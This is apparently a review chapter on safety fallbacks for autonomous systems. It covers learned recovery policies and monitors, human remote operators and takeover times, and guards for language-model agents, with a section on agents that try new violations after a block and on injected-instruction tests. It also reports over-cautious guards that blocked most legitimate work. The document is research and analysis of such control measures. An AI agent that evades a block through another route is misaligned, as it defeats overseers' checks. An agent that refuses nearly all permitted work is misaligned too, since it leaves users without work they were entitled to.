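Pandya and colleagues also trained a recovery policy to imitate the guard that had access to the exact state. When this policy steered all the time, it reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs, a higher rate than ReGuard's. They then used it as the fallback for a monitor based on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier that they had retrained for driving. This combination did not do substantially better than the agents did without a guard.

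The recovery policy was the same in both tests, but the monitor triggered it too late. Pandya and colleagues had trained the monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, not whether it would make a later crash unavoidable. The car covered 5 metres in each half-second step and, with a turning radius of 12 metres, could move only about 1 metre sideways in that distance. By the time a crash was one step away, even an excellent driver might have been unable to avoid it.

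With the same agents, ReGuard had the highest success rate of the guards tested. Its monitor learns from the same values as its recovery policy, so it tends to intervene while that policy can still help. This is a good argument for training the two together, but it also means they share mistakes. If the network misjudges an unfamiliar obstacle, the monitor may allow a dangerous action, and the recovery policy may choose another dangerous one if it does take over. Separate networks would be less likely to fail together, but the designer would then have to make sure the monitor accounts for what this particular fallback can do.

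LlamaGuard on its own had the fewest failures of any guard, but its only response was to stop, which meant ending the simulation just before the crash. The simulated car moved at constant speed and had no brakes, so a real one would have hit the obstacle. Pandya and colleagues say LlamaGuard got to "cheat" this way. LlamaGuard also did not help the agents reach the goal more often.

A failure rate can therefore be misleading on its own. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) requires reports to state both a robot's collision rate and how often it used its fallback.

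### Shopping carts and driving advice

In another test, Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard eight shopping carts to bring under a $50 budget by removing up to five items from each before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven, and so did GPT-4o without extra training. Llama models without extra training succeeded with four or five.

With so few carts, a difference of two or three could easily be luck. The task also probably didn't need a learned fallback. Removing the five most expensive items always leaves the lowest possible total, and a programmer could write that rule in a few lines. The test does show that a small model can learn, with 150 hours of training, to do something similar from the text of a web page.

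In a third test, ReGuard gave advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard stepped in only as needed, the share of runs that ended in failure fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With another simulated driver, which followed advice only if it sounded urgent, failures fell only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering choice in both cases, so the test measured whether it could give advice at the right time and persuade the driver to follow it.

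These tests were all in simulation, and newer models have superseded every general-purpose model in the comparison. Current models might steer much better without training. The finding about late monitors should stay true for longer, because it depends on how far ahead the monitor looks rather than on the choice of language model.

Pandya and colleagues also note that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm has occurred. Such a simulator is easy to build when the harm is exceeding a budget, but hard to build for other tasks, such as sending emails.

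### Learning to recover on a real robot

Learning recovery by trial and error is risky for a real robot, because it would have to practise in the states where a mistake does damage. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) avoids this by using human demonstrations. An operator steers the robot by remote control from near-failure back to safety, and the recovery policy learns from the recordings. The robot then practises its main task, which in one test was inserting a USB plug, with the recovery policy available as a fallback.

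SEVI's monitor estimates both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. It switches to the recovery policy if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence. This addresses a weakness of monitors such as Recovery RL's, which may confidently estimate a low risk in situations they have never encountered. In two simulated tasks and the USB task, SEVI had 13.4 to 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based learning methods.

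But the system does not apply the same test to the recovery action. If the monitor switches because a situation is unfamiliar, that situation may well be unfamiliar to the recovery policy too. The same risk estimates also shape the recovery policy's training, so a mistake in them can affect both the monitor and the recovery policy. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI does not guarantee zero violations.

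### Learning only the switch

One way to get a guarantee is to keep a fallback that engineers already trust and train a program only to decide when to use it. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) does this for a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the motors and opens a parachute. During training, the program lost one point if the drone left its permitted area and less if it opened the parachute. A larger penalty for opening the parachute makes the program take more risks before using it.

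Learning programs normally explore by trying actions at random, but a drone cannot close its parachute once it has opened. If it opened the parachute at random on 1 per cent of steps, it would complete a 1,000-step flight only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would have almost no successful flights to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues therefore had to limit random exploration.

They also restricted the switch to a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as speed, wind, and the distance to the edge of the permitted area. People can inspect a weighted sum, although a neural network might have made better decisions. In their experiments, the restricted switch consistently did better than a rule engineers had written by hand.

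Malaniya and colleagues study a learned switch that chooses at each step between a trained policy and a fallback that provably reaches a goal and stays there. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal. The guarantee does not cover what happens on the way, and they state that the method does not detect or prevent safety violations.

### Learning how the machine moves

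Goodall's method learns the machine's behaviour from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range with each prediction and widens the range where it has little data. The monitor uses these predictions in a run-time check like those already described. It allows an action only if the backup controller could very probably still bring the machine safely to an invariant set within a fixed number of steps.

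The small risks add up, so a designer who accepts a total risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps can allow each check a risk of only 0.001 per cent. Goodall proves that the total stays within the chosen limit if the statistical model is well calibrated and certain other assumptions hold.

One of those assumptions is that somebody has supplied a simple backup controller and an invariant set in which it works. Learning extends the region in which the agent can operate safely, but the proof still depends on this conventional fallback. The method would not help with a web page or a USB plug unless somebody could first build such a controller for the task.

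### A statistical limit on overconfidence

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) addresses fallbacks that are themselves learned. Its method corrects for overconfidence like ReGuard's while the system runs. After each step, it compares the predicted safety value with a new estimate based on what happened next. If the predictions have been too optimistic, it requires a higher value before letting the agent act.

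The designer chooses a target error rate, such as 20 per cent. After each prediction, the method adjusts a setting, with lower values meaning more caution. It lowers the setting by 0.04 if the prediction was too optimistic even with the current allowance, and raises it by 0.01 otherwise. Four good predictions offset one bad one, so the setting can stay level only if about one prediction in five is bad. If the setting falls too far, the method hands control to the fallback regardless of the prediction. Over 1,000 steps, starting from a setting of 0.2, the error rate must end up within 1.7 percentage points of the target.

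Huriot and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. Each figure is an average over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Guard | Steps judged unsafe | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

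With a 20 per cent target, the adaptive guard had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed one and used the fallback slightly less. But every guarded car reached only about one goal, compared with nearly six for the unguarded car.

The guarantee limits how often the predictions are wrong, but the method measures errors using the learned safety value, which can itself be wrong. If the network mistakes a wall for open road both before and after a step, the method records no error. The unsafe steps in the table are also identified using this learned value. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and write that their method does not certify the fallback as safe.

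They cite earlier work by Lin and Bansal that comes closer because it uses conformal prediction to check the learned recoverable set itself. Such a check can support a claim about the fallback, but the claim is probabilistic and applies only to states like those sampled.

### Putting a verified fallback underneath

Designers can still use a learned fallback first if they have a trusted one for the worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, place a learned system ahead of the emergency brake. The robots in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* also have a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in their operating range.

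The verified fallback then has to treat the learned one as another untrusted agent. In the earlier example of a machine drifting away from zero, the verified fallback had to take over from the agent at 3.75. If a learned recovery policy can push as hard as the agent, the verified fallback must take over from it at the same point. A learned policy that started at 3 might often bring the machine back before it reached 3.75. If the policy made the drift worse, the verified fallback would still start in time.

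## Can a person be the fallback?

When engineers cannot verify a fallback, they often hand control to a person. This seems to end the regress, because people can make sense of situations nobody planned for, and society accepts a driver's licence in place of a proof of safety.

A driving licence shows what someone can do while sitting at the wheel and watching the road, but it shows much less about what she can do if the car hands her control at 108 km/h while she is reading. To work as a fallback, a person has to be available, know what is going on, still have the skill, and act while the system is in the recoverable set. Because people are slow, that set is smaller for them than for a faster fallback.

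The system also has to do something while it waits for the person, so a human fallback usually needs an automatic one as well, even if that one only keeps the system still.

### Asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses what an idealised agent that learns from rewards can guarantee if it can ask a trusted mentor for help. The mentor may be a human or a program known to be safe.

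The agent has many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability. It keeps only the most probable ones, adding them in order until they cover a fixed share of the total probability, called β. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. At any step, it may let the mentor choose the action instead. It is more likely to do this when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's own worst case, and it always does so when that worst case is zero.

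Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't need to describe the event or even be able to recognise it.

The proof considers a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. Until then, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so it never becomes less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model, and the worst case for any action that causes the event is zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The bound is:

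probability that the agent causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is how probable the zero-reward model is relative to the true model. If c × w is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 99.999 per cent. An agent that pessimistic would presumably ask for help often at first.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about how good the mentor is, because it allows the mentor to cause the event. Designers can therefore rule out a catastrophe only if they trust the mentor never to cause it. If the mentor causes it even once, there is a precedent, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Nobody can build this agent for a complex world, because the calculation is feasible only with very simple models.

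Plaut, Zhu and Russell (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, 2024) look for an algorithm that needs less computation than reasoning over every possible world. In their model, the agent has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and can learn only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

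Their first result is that if the agent asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, so that knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent work out the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most groups, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

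The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The algorithm then mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. It asks for help at random times, and whenever the situation differs too much from those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero, and the gap between its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's also falls to zero.

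The share can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on the number of requests grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is 100,000 requests when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10.

This guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million steps without one. Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application if no such mentor exists.

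Both theories assume that the mentor answers at once and looks after only one agent. A company with thousands of cars and a few dozen staff cannot rely on either assumption.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

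The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at about the same time that staff fell behind, and cars waited at junctions for a reply.

Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars, which may be enough on a normal day. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so that 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 200 arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait more than four minutes.

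Waiting cars also create more work. Smith noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in the right order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

A filing with the California Public Utilities Commission records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to the city's transportation authority, the SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

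The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile phone networks too. Waymo blames the backlog of requests, but an outage that cut the cars off from remote staff altogether could be worse.

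Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is fair as far as staffing goes, but the rule for when cars request help was also part of the problem. Each request was reasonable on its own, but the rule didn't account for the fact that unfamiliar situations tend to reach the whole fleet together. A low average rate of requests, which the mentor theorems guarantee in the long run, is little help in estimating how many people a company needs on its worst day.

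Waymo has since trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It also announced an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The update makes the cars rely less on the human fallback, which had failed, and more on the driving software. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

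### Wrong help

A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet said why the agent gave that answer.

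The car was already doing the right thing when it requested help, and the human fallback made it less safe. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the ordinary standard of driving on that road was not high either.

Cohen and Hutter would trust a mentor to avoid disaster when acting, but warn that a mentor who only supervises may fail to recognise the actions that lead to one. The agent in Michigan might well have stopped for the bus if he or she had been driving. But answering a question about a distant scene is a different task, and a good driving record is weak evidence of skill at it.

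In 2026, seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey's office, in its *Remote Back Seat Operators* investigation, that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The school bus case counts against this. The assurance is also a little odd, because a car usually requests advice when its software has low confidence, and software that could always distinguish good advice from bad would have less need for it.

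Most of these companies let remote staff advise the car but not steer it. Tesla also lets its remote staff drive the car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which a remote operator drove into a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph and a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. In each case the car had got stuck or needed help finding its way. Crash reports leave out successful rescues and Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can work out a crash rate.

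Remote drivers also see the road with a delay. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 can make remote driving dangerous. In 300 milliseconds, a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 6 metres at 45 mph, before the operator has begun to react. Delay matters less for advice such as "go round the left side", because the car still does its own braking.

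Several companies said their cars are often designed to stop safely, typically at the roadside, if they cannot contact remote staff in time. In these designs, an automatic fallback backs up the human one.

### Drivers who have stopped watching

A person in the car has no network delay but may not be paying attention. Researchers usually use a simulator to measure how long such a person needs to take over. The car drives itself while the participant watches a film or plays a game, until an alarm signals them to take over. The takeover time is the time from the alarm until the participant starts to steer or brake, or otherwise resumes control.

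Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

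These figures may look better than they should because the situations were urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers who resumed control when nothing dangerous was happening took about 2 to 26 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 780 metres in 26 seconds, before it begins to brake.

If a designer allows only as much time as the average driver needs to take over, the automation will stop driving before about half of drivers are in control. The slowest drivers therefore matter most for safety.

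A driver can also take the wheel quickly and still drive badly. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. So a short average takeover time can mean that drivers were ready, or that the test gave them little warning.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants expect something to happen within the hour. A commuter whose car has not needed help for six months has less reason to stay alert.

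### Skills that fade

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper about industrial plants and aircraft, argues that when designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, people lose the practice they need for the tasks that remain. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they are most out of practice.

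Bainbridge also pointed out that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. People who approve a software agent's commands one after another face a similar problem.

Her argument implies that better automation can make the human fallback worse, because operators get less practice. If a system needs help only once in five years, many of its operators will never have done the job for real. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

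Later evidence suggests that some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

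This result is a problem for using a person as the fallback, because the person often has to start by working out what is wrong. A pilot who can still hold the aircraft level may pass a basic handling test but be unready for a real failure.

AI tools may have a similar effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. A few months later, after the AI had been introduced, the figure for colonoscopies done without it was 22.4 per cent. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Even so, a hospital that relies on doctors to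 carry on as before during an AI outage may find that they miss more adenomas than they did before the AI arrived.

### Proving it in a drill

One proposal would require an organisation to demonstrate its human fallback before an AI runs a critical system, and regularly afterwards. A chemical plant, for example, might have to operate for 72 hours without its AI. Observers would record how long the staff took to steady the plant, how many errors they made, and what share of the workforce had ever taken part. The plant would have to decide beforehand which signs of trouble mean the AI must be switched off, and which operator on the shift may do it without asking anyone.

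The plant's automatic emergency shutdown, which can usually stop the equipment without the AI, would stay on throughout the drill. The drill tests whether people can still run the plant. When the AI comes back, it would at first only give advice, so that the staff could compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

Koopman asked for something similar after the power cut, saying in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some sort of proof that a robotaxi company could handle an earthquake. A law that only requires human oversight does not produce such proof.

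Cost is an obvious objection. Three days is 0.8 per cent of a year, so if an AI raises a plant's output by 5 per cent, running without it for that long loses only about 0.04 per cent of annual output. Extra staff and training will probably cost far more, particularly if the company bought the AI to employ fewer people. In a hospital, patients also bear the consequences of a slower service.

A drill on a live system can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl disaster happened during a safety test. Simulators avoid this risk, and airlines rely on them heavily, but Bainbridge noted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

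Staff who know the date of a drill will prepare for it, and the company may put its best people on that shift. Unannounced drills are more realistic but riskier. Even an unannounced drill is an easy test if the AI simply shuts off. In a real failure, the AI may keep giving plausible but wrong advice for an hour before anyone notices, and other equipment may fail at the same time.

These objections are good reasons to start with exercises on paper and in simulators, and to switch off one unit before a whole plant. They don't seem strong enough to justify skipping drills, because if a company finds a drill too dangerous, its staff probably could not cope with a real failure either.

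Some systems cannot return to manual operation. Seventy people cannot drive 3,000 robotaxis, for example. Waymo could instead rehearse having its cars park out of the way and return to their depots in waves, as it eventually arranged on the night of the power cut. It could also send its staff several thousand simulated requests in an hour, without stopping any cars, and measure how long the last one waits for an answer.

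## What can a software agent do when its action is blocked?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, sending an email or paying a bill, and software tools carry them out. Guards for these agents usually check each proposed action and block it if it breaks a rule. A blocked agent can wait without the risk of a physical crash that a car or an aircraft faces, so blocking is usually safe if the agent has not changed anything yet. But many tasks take several steps, and stopping between two of them can leave things worse than before the agent began.

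### A booking stopped halfway

Suppose a customer asks an agent to move her from a Friday flight to a Saturday one for no more than £90. The agent cancels her Friday seat, takes £90 from her card and proposes to buy the Saturday seat. The fare has just risen to £120, so the guard blocks the purchase. The guard applied its rule correctly, but the customer now has no seat and has been charged £90.

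Designers of language-model agents mostly choose among six fallbacks:

| Fallback | What happens to the booking | What the designer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Block and stop | Nothing more: the customer has paid and has no seat | It is safe to stay in the state where the agent stopped |
| Retry with feedback | The agent learns that the fare is too high and looks for another seat | The agent can find an acceptable action, and the guard will recognise it |
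| Repair | A separate program alters the purchase, perhaps to a cheaper seat | Somebody has defined correctly which changes the customer would accept |
| Undo | The system refunds the £90 and tries to rebook Friday | Every completed step has a reverse that still works |
| Quit | The agent gives up and reports what it has done | The agent notices trouble early enough, and its report is true |
| Ask | A person decides whether to pay £120 | Someone answers well, before both seats have gone |

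A learned recovery policy such as ReGuard's is another option, but training it would require first building a realistic simulator of airlines and card payments.

### What blocking can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out mathematically which rules a guard can enforce if it sees every action before it happens and nobody can reverse an action. The guard must stop every violation and never interfere with an agent that is following the rules. It can do both only if each violation happens at a specific action and the guard can recognise that action from what the agent has done so far. A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets these conditions, as does a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

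A rule that something must eventually happen does not meet these conditions. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. If the guard lets a payment through, the agent may never send the confirmation. If the guard blocks the payment, it also obstructs agents that would have sent the confirmation. A guard that could delay actions could hold the payment until the agent proposed the confirmation, but that would not help in a shop that confirms an order only after receiving the money.

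"The customer must end up with a seat" is a rule of this kind, so no guard can enforce it by blocking actions. But a guard can enforce "never cancel the old seat until the airline has confirmed the new one", which would have prevented the booking problem. Designers can often replace a rule about the outcome with one about the order of steps, though they have to think of it before the agent starts.

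Ray's proof treats a block as an action with no outside effect, so a block can never break a rule. This is reasonable if the rules concern only what the agent does. But the customer is harmed by an omission, which the proof does not count. Ray notes that the proof also leaves out the delays, retries and side effects a block can cause, and that these need a separate model.

The theorem also assumes that the guard's information is correct. A guard can easily add up payments, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement. Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them violations, and set each judge's threshold to guarantee that it missed no more than a chosen share of violations. When that share was 5 per cent, every judge had to block every instruction.

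The small sample is enough to explain this, because Ray set the thresholds with half of the violations, at most 18, and a guarantee of 5 per cent needs at least 19 (1/0.05 − 1). With a limit of 10 per cent, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. A guard this cautious would interrupt tasks constantly, so what happens after a block would matter even more.

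### Trying again

Many guards return the reason for blocking an action and let the agent propose another. *The Verifier Tax* found that blocked agents often keep repeating themselves, so these guards need a limit on attempts.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested such a limit on an agent that operates a desktop computer. They wrote 45 tasks in which the request was harmless but the computer's contents created a hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. Deleting all the history is convenient but destroys records the user wanted to keep. When the guard blocked an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could try twice more. If the guard rejected all three proposals, the run ended.

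| Outcome | Without a guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task safely | 28 | 28 |
| Finished the task but caused harm | 17 | 15 |
| Run ended after three rejected proposals | – | 2 |

The guard turned one harmful run into a safe one. It also ended two runs, one that was harmful without the guard and one that was safe. It made little difference because it seldom detected the problem. When Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested it on single actions from similar tasks, it classified only half of them correctly, so the retry limit rarely applied. They also count a run as harmful only if the agent finished the task, so a run that ended after the agent had deleted half the history would not count as harmful.

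Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, also allow two retries, then block the action permanently and alert a person, who receives the full history. They tested their guard on 580 tasks, such as managing calendars and customer orders, of which an agent had failed 151 and completed 429. The guard rescued 30 of the failed tasks and spoiled 2 of the completed ones.

These results are probably better because of the kinds of mistake involved. The guard checked for missing details, skipped steps and pointless calls. If it reports that the customer number is missing, the agent's next step is clear. The desktop agent, by contrast, had to recognize that an action that would complete the task would also destroy something the user had not mentioned.

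The results also warrant caution. Most of the paper's authors work for Vectara, whose agent platform is one of three in the benchmark. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped to write the tasks, ran the guard and judged the results, although its judgements agreed with people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases. The tools returned prepared answers, so a permanent block could not leave a real customer without help. The test measured whether agents completed their tasks, but not whether the alerts helped anyone to rescue a task.

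A guard can also have the agent drop only the harmful part of a plan. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard to output "proceed", "refuse" or "update". After an "update", the agent revises its plan using the guard's written advice, and the guard checks the new plan. This can repeat up to a fixed number of attempts.

Sun and colleagues tested the new guard on ordinary requests into which someone had mixed a harmful instruction. They also tested an older guard, which rates actions as safe or unsafe, in the same system. With an agent based on the model Qwen3-32B, the harmful instruction succeeded at similar rates, 11.6 per cent with the new guard and 9.8 per cent with the older one. But the agent completed the legitimate part of the task in 60.8 per cent of cases with the new guard and only 1.3 per cent with the older one.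 The new guard had an advantage in this comparison, because Sun and colleagues trained it for this system. Still, the results show that a guard can score well on safety while stopping the agent from doing almost any of its legitimate work.

### What an agent does after a block

A block changes what the agent sees, so it can change what the agent tries next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically when nobody blocks them. After a first block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. In the booking, the second agent might try to pay for the Saturday seat with a card belonging to the customer's employer. The difference would not appear in any record of the agents working without a guard.

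Ray looked for this effect by running the same 389 tasks with and without a guard. The tasks contained hostile instructions, and Ray counted how often the agent carried them out:

| Guard | Attack succeeded only without the guard | Attack succeeded only with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lenient | 29 | 22 |

The lenient guard may have caused almost as many successful attacks as it prevented. Ray takes the cases in the last column as proof that blocking changes later behaviour, but some of them may be due to chance, if the agent would have acted differently on a second run even without blocking. The strict guard helped much more, but in a larger set of runs it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

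Designers therefore need to test a guard by letting the agent continue after each block and seeing how the task ends, not just by running the guard on a list of recorded actions. The guard should probably also remember what it has blocked. In a small mathematical model of an agent that retries once, Ray calculated the lowest penalty from unnecessary blocks that a guard could incur while keeping the risk under 5 per cent. The penalty was 0.55 for a guard that remembered earlier events and 1.14 for one that always applied the same threshold.

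### Repairing the action with a proof

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lets a separate program correct the blocked action. Sankar and colleagues write the agent's rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The guard allows a tool call only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every check finishes without an error. Requirements can refer to past events, such as "the customer has confirmed this exchange". Sankar and colleagues proved that the program making this decision follows a separate logical definition of the rules.

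Repair then works in these steps:

1. The designers list possible changes to a call and define which of them preserve what the user wanted.
2. The program tries the changes in order and looks for a proof that the rules allow the altered call.
3. Lean's proof checker verifies the proof.
4. The altered call goes through the ordinary guard, because the facts may have changed since the search.

Suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend another 70. The program can reduce the 70 to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. As with Jackson and colleagues' certified control, nobody has to trust the search, because the checker rejects wrong answers.

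Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by the values in a call, such as an amount. The program found a proven repair for 88 of them, or 35 per cent, typically in 2 milliseconds. The working guard does not yet use these repairs, so the test does not show how many more tasks an agent would complete with them. Many other refusals cannot be fixed by changing a value. Of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped in the main tests, 338 were changes the customer had not confirmed.

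The proof shows that the rules allow the altered call, but not that the customer would want it. A repair program might find a Sunday seat for £85, which is within the budget but useless to someone attending a wedding on Saturday. The trusted base therefore includes the designers' definition of an acceptable change, along with the rules and the records the guard reads.

Sankar and colleagues also compared giving the agent a reason with a bare refusal. In tests with five models, the agents corrected 48 actions when given reasons, up from 34 with bare refusals. They completed 72.7 per cent of tasks with no guard, 68.9 per cent with bare refusals and 70.9 per cent with reasons. Unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, while guarded agents carried out none. The largest model, however, completed fewer tasks when given reasons.

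Retrying is risky when nobody knows whether the first attempt worked. If the connection fails while the agent is charging a card, a second attempt may charge it again. LeanGuard therefore records a permitted call before the tool runs and does not let the agent repeat a single-use operation while the result is unknown. This prevents a double charge, but the agent may be stuck until someone finds out what happened.

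### Quitting and asking

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guard that is uncertain which theory of the world is correct. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it plans for the worst plausible theory, so it rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

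Suppose three theories disagree about cancelling the Friday seat first, and α is 0.2:

| Theory | Probability | Running total | Needed to stay | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday seats are plentiful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1% |
| They are selling quickly | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 20% |
| They have almost gone | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 90% |

The guard drops the last theory and uses the highest remaining risk, 20 per cent. If the designer's limit is 5 per cent, the guard rejects the action. With a smaller α, the guard keeps more theories and is more cautious. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the true risk will probably never exceed the guard's estimate. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the guard considers from the start.

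Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not provide a safe alternative to a rejected action. In their experiment, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and an option "exploded" if its reward was too high. The agent could not choose options the guard rejected, and the run ended if the guard rejected all ten. The researchers did not need to assume that a safe option existed, because ending the run meant losing future rewards but did not count as harm.

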